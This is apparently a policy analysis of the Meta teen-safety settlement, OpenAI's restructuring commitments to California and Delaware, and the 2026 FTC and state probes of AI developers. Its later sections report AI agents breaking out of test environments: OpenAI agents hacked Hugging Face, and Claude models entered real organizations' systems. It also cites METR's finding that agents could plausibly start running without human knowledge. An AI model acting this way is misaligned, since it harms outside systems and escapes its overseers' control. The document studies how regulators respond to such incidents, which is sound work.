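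| Method and deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 | Misclassified out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, within one year | 3% (300 teenagers) | 10% (1,000) | 1,300 |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% (700) | 14% (1,400) | 2,100 |
| Meta's own, within two years | 5% (500) | 10% (1,000) | 1,500 |

Meta can therefore comply in the first year even if its own method lets through more than twice as many of the younger teenagers as a commercial method could. The judgment closes one loophole by treating a method that Meta develops or buys as commercial if its technology and methodology are the same as, or functionally identical to, those of a commercial product.

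The number of teenagers with adult accounts could be much higher than in the table, because the ceilings exclude "method circumvention." If another 800 of the older teenagers fooled a commercial method, for example by drawing on facial hair before a face scan, 1,800 of the 10,000 would have adult accounts and Meta would still be within the 10 percent limit. Meta would also have some reason to describe ordinary errors as circumvention, so an auditor would need to check how it classified them.

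Repeated attempts create a similar problem. If a method wrongly passes 10 percent of 17-year-olds and each attempt is independent, a 17-year-old who tries three times has about a 27 percent chance of passing at least once. Attempts by the same person are unlikely to be fully independent, since a face that looks older one day will probably look older the next. But the risk remains, and the judgment therefore requires Meta to limit the number of attempts.

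Meta must also monitor for teenagers who have already evaded the age check. If a user's behavior suggests that an account marked as adult probably belongs to such a teenager, Meta must ask for another age check. A user who refuses gets a teenager's account. The same monitoring covers children under 13 who passed as older. This duty is in addition to the evaluation duty, and it partly makes up for the exclusion of circumvention from the ceilings. The judgment does not set a target for how many evaders Meta must catch.

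The judgment sets no ceiling for the opposite mistake, classifying an adult as a teenager. A method that classified every user as a teenager would have a false positive rate of zero. Meta has a commercial reason not to go that far, since adults limited to two hours a day on its products would see fewer ads. But a regulator that limits only one kind of error should expect the company to make more of the other, and Meta could meet the ceilings by making the test more cautious and leaving adults to appeal. The judgment requires a conspicuous appeals process with timely decisions and reasons, but it does not cap the number of appeals or set a deadline for deciding them.

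Meta must test each method every year. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that the numbers broadly follow the more detailed requirements in legislation, without matching them exactly. The FTC had similarly borrowed from the Safeguards Rule when it wrote its data security orders.

Testing can require data that a company may not otherwise be free to use. Meta must develop a model for detecting children under 13, which it can train only with children's data. The attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over the data the model needs, and Meta's duty to build and test a prototype within a year depends on that release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Meta may use this data to develop, train, test and measure the model, but not for advertising or marketing.

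### An auditor with access to raw data

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, half as long as most of the obligations last. Meta and a bipartisan committee from at most six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. They had until October 26, 2026, to choose one, unless the parties extended the deadline. Under the 2020 privacy order, Meta chooses its assessor and the FTC can only reject the choice. Joint selection gives the states more influence than the FTC has, but Meta can still refuse a firm it thinks will be too demanding.

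The auditor's access is much broader than Guidehouse's was. It includes Meta's staff and systems, raw and aggregated data, and internal documents and communications. The auditor could therefore recalculate an error rate from individual test results and ask the engineers why any were missing. The auditor cannot see material protected by legal privilege, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes.

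The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise nonbinding. A state that wants more than Meta offers must use the judgment's enforcement procedure and, if necessary, go to court. A state can take legal action immediately if it believes a threat to public health or safety requires it.

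The public will see only summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Tech Policy Press that it was important for someone independent to verify Meta's statements. But he objected that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents could not see the data and judge the risks for themselves. Confidentiality may make Meta's staff more candid with the auditor, and publishing some details would help teenagers evade the age checks. Neither reason would justify withholding the measured error rates, which outsiders would need in order to check whether Meta was meeting the ceilings.

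Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, had a more basic objection. He wanted "effectiveness obligations" and independent measurement of harm to young people. The judgment caps Meta's error rates in sorting users by age and limits time on the apps, but Meta could meet all these terms without any improvement in teenagers' mental health. The housing settlement had a similar weakness because its targets measured ad impressions, not access to homes. Error rates are easier to put in a judgment because Meta largely controls them, whereas a teenager's health also depends on family, school and other companies' apps.

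### Terms aimed at competitors

A teenager who reaches Instagram's two-hour limit can switch to TikTok. Teenagers would then benefit less from the limit and Meta would lose users, so Meta and the states both had a reason to bring competitors under the same rules. The settlement could not bind companies that had not signed it, so they wrote terms that make it worthwhile for the states to pursue those companies.

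The largest incentive is a conditional payment of about $5.3 billion, which Meta says is 30 percent of the total. In an open letter quoted in IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, Meta explained that the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age assurance, and paying an amount matching the 30 percent. Half of Meta's payment depends on each company. If both agreed, the states would collect about $5.3 billion from each of the three companies, nearly $16 billion more in total than if neither did.

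Bansal and Hendrix, who read the settlement itself, report that its conditions also cover Snap. They describe three ways in which competitors can bring about what the settlement calls "Industry-Wide Adoption":

- They can agree to substantially similar terms in a settlement, a consent decree or another commitment.
- A state or federal law or regulation can impose equivalent duties on them.
- They can comply voluntarily, if someone verifies that they do.

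Industry-wide adoption would also require Meta to lengthen the nightly block and shorten the daily limit. The arrangement can end if a new competitor appears. A new app counts if it works much like the existing ones, has at least 5 million teenage users and holds their attention for at least 30 minutes a day, for four months in a row.

Under the equal-terms clauses, a state that settles comparable claims with another social media company on terms more favorable to that company must give Meta the same treatment. This discourages states from offering TikTok an easier deal. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, all the participating states get them within 30 days. That protects states that settled early, but it also gives Meta a strong reason to refuse any one state's request for stricter terms.

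These clauses give Meta unusually mixed interests, because it gains if competitors face the same limits but then owes the states $5.3 billion. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal. The concern is that one company has negotiated rules for its competitors without their participation. Competitors can still refuse the terms and defend themselves in court, so the criticism would be stronger if a legislature simply copied them into law.

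Copying them may not be possible in any case. AEI also reports the criticism that a statute compelling some of the changes would violate the First Amendment. A company can consent to limits that a legislature could not impose, which is an advantage of settlement for a regulator but a problem for industry-wide adoption. If courts struck down a law with the same limits, the states would have to rely on further settlements or voluntary compliance. According to Meta's description, a law would not release the conditional money anyway, because it would not make YouTube or TikTok pay the matching amounts.

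The settlement states that it does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, JURIST reports. A parent who sued TikTok in Florida or Texas could not treat the two-hour limit as an established measure of reasonable conduct. Private parties also have no right to sue Meta for breaking the settlement's terms. They can still pursue their own claims, and thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts are continuing, according to EPIC.

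The terms may still affect those cases indirectly. Experts told Tech Policy Press that other platforms would find it harder to argue that stricter safety measures are impossible once Meta has adopted them. Jennifer King of Stanford University thought the settlement also put AI developers "on notice" that they would not have five to seven years to work out how to protect young users.

There is little evidence that competitors have followed. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that neither TikTok nor YouTube answered *Fortune*'s request for comment on the day Meta published its letter. Coverage of the settlement mentions no commitment from Snap. Clay Calvert, a technology policy scholar at AEI, said the deal offered TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, "a clear off-ramp" from future state lawsuits, but that they might object to the design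 changes or the price. A company that expects to win in court, or to settle for much less than $5.3 billion, has little reason to accept. The states would need a credible threat of litigation to change that, as they did with Meta.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports and official announcements gave several totals for the settlement, mainly because they counted different things:

| Published figure | What it covers |
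|---|---|
| $12 billion | Guaranteed payments to the 52 jurisdictions |
| About $5 billion, or $5.3 billion by Meta's account | Payments that depend on competitors |
| $17.1 billion, often rounded to $17 billion | The most Meta could pay the 52 jurisdictions |
| $18 billion | Apparently the $17.1 billion plus a separate settlement with Texas |

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a deal with Meta for "over $1 billion" on the same day, ESG Dive reported, which brings the combined total to slightly more than $18 billion. Thirty percent of $17.1 billion is about $5.1 billion, so Meta may have calculated its $5.3 billion figure from a larger base of nearly $17.7 billion.

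The guaranteed $12 billion is the best measure of what Meta has agreed to pay, because the rest depends on companies that have not agreed to anything. The states can spend the money on after-school programs, youth mental health services and other remedies. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, called the sum inadequate, noting that the whole settlement was worth roughly 1 percent of Meta's market value.

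### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

EFF objects mainly to the age checks. To find the teenagers, Meta has to assess everyone, which threatens the anonymity of adults who gain no new privacy protection. The judgment requires Meta to delete data it collects solely for age assurance within "a reasonable period of time," but does not define that period. Meta can keep some information about the checks for longer to detect circumvention, and must delete it within 90 days of no longer needing it. EFF also points out that the proactive monitoring requires Meta to study its users' behavior for another decade, and that the settlement does not stop attorneys general from seeking user data for their own investigations.

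A regulator cannot require a company to keep its error rate low and detect evasion while forbidding it to collect the data needed for both. The judgment could still have been stricter about deletion, since experts can argue over what "reasonable" means, the same problem that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD.

EFF thinks the restrictions treat teenagers' social media use as frivolous, even though some teenagers use it for research or activism and some are free only late at night. A teenager who wants looser limits has to link the account to a parent's. The parent then learns the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of anyone who messages the teenager, and is notified if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. EFF would have preferred tools that users of any age could control themselves.

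EFF's objection to the judgment's content restrictions is its most important one for other consent orders. Meta already limited what teenagers could see, and the judgment largely defines inappropriate content by Meta's own published standards. Those standards were voluntary, but a state can now go to court over how Meta applies them. EFF fears that an attorney general could use this power to press Meta to hide information about abortion medication or sexual health, which Meta has sometimes removed under the same standards. EFF also argues that Meta has given up First Amendment defenses it could otherwise have raised.

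An attorney general would still have to persuade a judge that the judgment required Meta to hide the material. But many disputes never reach a judge, and a company facing 52 enforcers may find it easier to remove a post than to defend it. Turning a company's own policy into a binding duty is convenient for a regulator because the company cannot easily claim that it did not understand the rule. This works better for a policy about testing or reporting than for one about which lawful information people may see.

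### New Mexico's verdict

New Mexico did not join the settlement because it had already taken Meta to trial on its own. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered Meta to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and added $567 million, bringing the total to about $942 million.

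New Mexico attorney general Raúl Torrez told *Fortune* that the national settlement was historic but weaker than what the state had won in court. He said it lacks a direct ban on romantic and sexualized conversations between AI chatbots and minors, and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, objected that the settlement leaves recommendation algorithms on by default.

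New Mexico's award comes to roughly $440 for each of its approximately 2.1 million residents. The $12 billion guaranteed to the 52 participating jurisdictions comes to about $42 per resident, or around $60 if Meta also makes the conditional payments. New Mexico also obtained findings that Meta broke the law, whereas Meta admitted nothing to the other states.

This comparison favors litigation too strongly if it ignores the risk that Torrez could have lost. An attorney general who settles accepts less partly to avoid that risk. The New Mexico verdict probably helped the other states too, because it had recently shown Meta what a jury might do. Gioino reports that in April Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the state's court order. Meta can make that threat to a state with 2.1 million people, but it could hardly withdraw from most of the United States.

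The equal-terms clause does not clearly extend New Mexico's protections to the other states, because it applies to stricter terms that Meta agrees to, not to terms that a judge imposes. Shortly before the Oakland trial began, Torrez was drafting a state bill to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots. The bill would also apply to companies that had never settled a case.

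## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware won commitments from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, without suing, whereas the states had to sue Meta to obtain its settlement. The two states' attorneys general supervised OpenAI as a charity, and OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object to its plan to reorganize. In October 2025, it promised them that a committee of its nonprofit would keep the power to stop the release of an AI model. The promises determine who makes safety decisions at OpenAI but do not require any particular test.

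### Why OpenAI needed the states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors misuse its assets, so suing them falls largely to the state. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere, and this includes OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

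OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that built and sold its AI. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control and operate as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told LAist that nonprofit status had made it hard to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. Critics cited by The Markup (2025) feared that other startups would copy the plan, using a nonprofit's tax advantages first and taking the profits later.

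Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser to analyze the restructuring. California attorney general Rob Bonta also investigated. In 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI proposed instead that the nonprofit would control the new company. In April of that year, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers told him in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions."

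Neither attorney general had to prove that OpenAI had broken a law. If they had objected, OpenAI would have had to abandon the restructuring or risk a long court fight while investors waited. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day.

### What OpenAI promised

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The company's charter contains the same rule.

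The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. OpenAI agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release." Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the safety information its directors receive.

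The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It has these rights only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission or a material cut in the rights attached to those shares. Delaware has a similar right to notice.

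| Commitment | Who applies it inside OpenAI | What an attorney general can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The company's directors and the committee | Ask a court to enforce the rule |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company | Ask a court to protect the power; California also receives the contract and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
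| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | Review a proposed change during the notice period and, if necessary, sue to stop it |
| Notice of major changes | The nonprofit | Demand missing information; California can also charge the nonprofit for expert help |

California would take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted. Jennings's announcement names no court, but she could presumably sue on behalf of the beneficiaries she represents. The California memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It gives Bonta notice of major changes but no power to veto them, so he would have to persuade a judge to block one. Because the memorandum is a signed agreement, not a court judgment, a breach would not by itself put OpenAI in contempt.

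The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. A later attorney general could therefore release OpenAI without a judge's approval or public comment. Both attorneys general are elected. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in that year's Democratic primary in Delaware.

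### Who decides and what to test

Neither the California memorandum nor the commitments that Jennings published set an evaluation threshold, a monitoring standard or a deadline for reporting incidents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, compared the two agreements paragraph by paragraph and lists no such term in either. The nearest terms are loose duties for OpenAI to continue taking measures against risks "to teens and others" and to give California "timely information about its operations" before regular meetings. Senior company staff must be available for these meetings every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.

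The memorandum mentions "applicable risk thresholds" but does not define them. They are presumably the ones in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, which OpenAI wrote and can change. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. The policy contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level of danger it recognizes, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have reached it in hacking, and only then announced that it would revise the policy.

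OpenAI also published a second policy in May 2026 to comply with European rules and with S.B. 53, California's law for frontier developers. It is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators. Under the second policy, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input." The attorneys general had no say over either policy.

Duties about who decides have an advantage over fixed tests because a committee can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw in 2025, and can stop a model that has passed every test on the list. But these duties are hard to enforce. A judge could easily check whether Kolter had joined the company's board, but deciding whether directors had considered only the mission would require evidence of what they discussed and why they voted as they did. A committee that approved every model after a brief presentation might not violate the memorandum.

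Facebook's 2020 order combined an independent board committee with documented reviews of new products and an outside assessor, whereas OpenAI's agreements rely only on such a committee.

### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. At other times, he said, its requests for more data had delayed a release, and the company had not resisted. This is the best available answer to Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what danger. The committee also had its powers before the restructuring, so the attorneys general may have had no part in the delays, although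 they did make those powers harder to remove.

OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision.

The committee faced a more serious test in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The power to halt releases was little help because the models did the damage during testing. The committee also oversees development, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known of the warning signs. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required." A server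 crashed on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

The memorandum does little to ensure the committee learns of such events. It entitles Kolter to whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but if staff never send the directors a warning, they need not send it to him either. A duty to report incidents would have closed this gap by requiring staff to tell the committee, and perhaps the states, within a fixed number of hours.

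The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive as of September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." The memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for free, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute about what it needs. But nearly all the directors who would have to demand this support also sit on the company's board.

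OpenAI had a year to appoint at least one more director, besides Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only on its board, which *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, considers the bare minimum. Christiano's expertise may matter more than the number of such directors if the committee or the board uses it.

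### Investigations and a trial that settled little

California and Delaware have both investigated OpenAI since the Hugging Face attack. Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served one too. Neither attorney general appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the restructuring agreements.

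When California sued OpenAI that month, it relied on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although it named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company. The choice is understandable because unfair competition law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not, and because it is easier to prove that a company made misleading statements about its safeguards than that its directors had the wrong motives. Bonta had reserved all his rights, so the memorandum did not bar the suit. Facebook, by contrast, got a release from past claims in its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

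The suit also casts doubt on the value of the regular meetings. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a year of promised access had not given California the information it needed to understand the company's failures.

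No court has decided whether the restructuring was lawful. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for breach of charitable trust, among other claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial, and on May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. She accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

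The trial produced evidence that critics have used against the agreements. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It wanted him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the memorandum. Altman and two colleagues, one of them a director, personally owned shares in Cerebras.

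This complaint has some legal force. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed every fact material to his review. If he found an omission, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him, though undoing a completed restructuring would be far harder than blocking a proposed one.

### Better than the first plan

Supporters of the agreements judge them mostly by their structure. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed a solution that kept a nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but insisted it was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

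In September 2026 the coalition rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found OpenAI plainly compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the company's directors. The ratings come from opponents of the deal, but the eight presumptions also show that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was meeting those commitments. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, and OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on its mission, which was due that autumn.

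### Charity law as leverage

Most frontier developers were never charities. Google and Meta were founded as ordinary businesses, and Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a form that does not by itself place a company under charity supervision. An attorney general could not use charity law to demand a safety committee from any of them. Bartlett considered it unusual that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and that, as a result, a minority owner oversees the company.

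Even with OpenAI, the states had most of their leverage before they agreed not to object. They may regain some if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. California would have to be notified if the offering affected the nonprofit's special shares or its control of the company, but OpenAI would no longer need the state's assurance the way it did in 2025. OpenAI's experience also gives future founders a reason to avoid the nonprofit form.

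OpenAI made concessions because it wanted something the attorneys general could delay, much as Cruise depended on a California permit. Regulators could have similar leverage when a company needs some other approval. A company that wants to merge with a rival may need antitrust clearance, for example, but the reviewing agency is supposed to protect competition and would have trouble justifying a demand for biological weapons tests.

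The terms of the OpenAI agreements are easier to reuse than the leverage behind them. A consent order could require any developer to give an independent committee its own staff, the power to stop a release, and the right to receive incident reports promptly. The order could also specify tests for the committee to apply to each model, which the OpenAI agreements do not.

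## The 2026 investigations and lawsuits against AI developers

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because it began as a charity, but consumer protection law applies to any company that sells AI to the public. In 2026, federal and state officials used that law against frontier developers. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and at least eleven states have sued OpenAI. As of December 5, 2026, none of these cases appears to have led to a consent order.

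### Agents outside the test environment

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, over many steps. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack to learn how dangerous it is. These tests should run on machines cut off from the outside world. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Reuters later reported that the agents had already probed the site in May.

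OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. In late July it found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests it ran with an outside partner. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) dates the earliest incident to April. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

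NHTSA's deadline for reporting a crash starts when the company learns of it. A similar deadline for AI developers would not have exposed the Anthropic incidents any sooner, because nobody knew of them for about three months. A reporting requirement does little unless developers must also look for incidents.

Developers had some warning that agents might act without permission. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on their own without human knowledge, but that they could not hide a large operation of this kind from an active investigation. In Wyndham's case, the Third Circuit held that a company can be liable for harm it made easier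 and could have foreseen. Findings like METR's would make it harder for a developer to argue that a later escape was unforeseeable.

### The FTC's inquiry

Accounts conflict on when the FTC began its inquiry. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, a spokesperson said the agency opened it in the summer. A senior official told the *New York Post* on September 30 that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago," but also that it predated the Hugging Face incident. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* gives a more plausible account, in which Ferguson was already concerned about the companies and the attack made the matter more urgent.

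The FTC confirmed the inquiry on September 30. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) called it the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents. House Democrats had pressed both companies for answers in August, but only the FTC had begun to use compulsory powers.

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. They cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. This combination suggests that staff are considering both of the FTC's usual theories, unfairness and deception. Records of incidents and safeguards could support an unfairness claim, and comparing them with the marketing could show that a company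 misled its customers. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We will engage constructively with the FTC," quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies. It confirmed the demands but did not name the other individuals. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic, which was pitching its stock market debut to investors the same day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This shows that Anthropic thinks the FTC might seek more than money, though it is not a prediction, since a company about to sell shares has every reason to list whatever might go wrong.

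The inquiry is separate from a study of chatbots and children that the FTC began in September 2025. For that study, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their products (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025).

Investigations do not always lead to cases. In July 2023 a leak revealed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, but no public complaint or order has followed. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reported doubts about how deep the new inquiry would go, given the Trump administration's light touch.

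### Whether Section 5 fits

At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents to carry out security tests that end in real hacks. He rejected the idea that an agent is to blame, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

*The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan for IAPP, contrasts this with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case two years earlier. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for what its customers might do, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests themselves.

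Section 5 also has an advantage over the laws against hacking, because the FTC does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

The harder part of an unfairness case would be showing substantial injury to consumers, because the most obvious victim, Hugging Face, was a company. Wyndham's weak security exposed its own guests' card numbers, and the guests lost money. To make a similar case against OpenAI, the FTC would probably need evidence that people who used Hugging Face lost data, money or time, or were likely to. Anthropic's incidents may be even harder to bring under Section 5, since two of the organizations did not notice them.

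Zweifel-Keegan also argues that Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need permanent records of who authorized an agent's task and what limits they set. This overstates the remark's legal force. The Third Circuit thought that even the FTC's signed consent orders gave little guidance on what Section 5 specifically required, and a comment at a conference has less authority than an order. Companies may keep such logs anyway, because they expect the FTC to ask for them.

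The government has issued one demand that applies to the whole industry. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created and Ferguson co-chairs, responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that AI companies must notify it immediately of incidents and fix them. The announcement itself doesn't give the task force power to penalize companies, so a company that reported late would face a penalty only if some other law provided for one. NHTSA, for example, can penalize a company for an incomplete crash report because a statute lets it demand the report.

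### METR as a source of information

News reports differ on METR's role in the inquiry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes an FTC investigation of the leading labs and "a prominent safety watchdog," and Zweifel-Keegan also counts METR among those under investigation. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from METR and the companies.

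METR is more likely to be a source of evidence for the FTC than a target. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had it independently investigate their security incidents, so it holds evidence the FTC would want. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone with relevant evidence, and receiving one is not an accusation. The FTC Act also generally limits the agency's consumer protection powers over organizations to those that operate for their own or their members' profit, so a case against a genuine nonprofit would be difficult. When the FTC sent its October demands, it postponed those to third-party organizations, and it has not publicly cleared METR.

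Developers voluntarily give METR access to confidential models and records. If what METR learns can end up with the FTC, a developer's lawyers may advise sharing less, which could make it harder for outside evaluators to become a regular part of AI safety. An independent assessor under a consent order has less of this problem because the order can require the company to cooperate.

### Promises made at the White House

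On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Trump hosted the leaders of the largest AI companies. According to Constantin, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed a voluntary safety accord, and Trump afterwards backed self-regulation. The Milwaukee Sun reported that the companies agreed to establish voluntary standards. Zweifel-Keegan describes them as committing to build governance practices and "new layers of accountability" into their AI development.

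He also argues that the FTC can enforce these commitments. The reasoning is older than the accord. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a similar set of promises at the Biden White House. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) made the case that breaking them could be deception under Section 5. It runs as follows:

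- The companies affirmed the commitments in public, and several repeated them on their own websites, where customers could read them.
- The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the company made it and whether or not any law required it. The agency has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs.
- The FTC judges a promise by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting does not necessarily protect the company.
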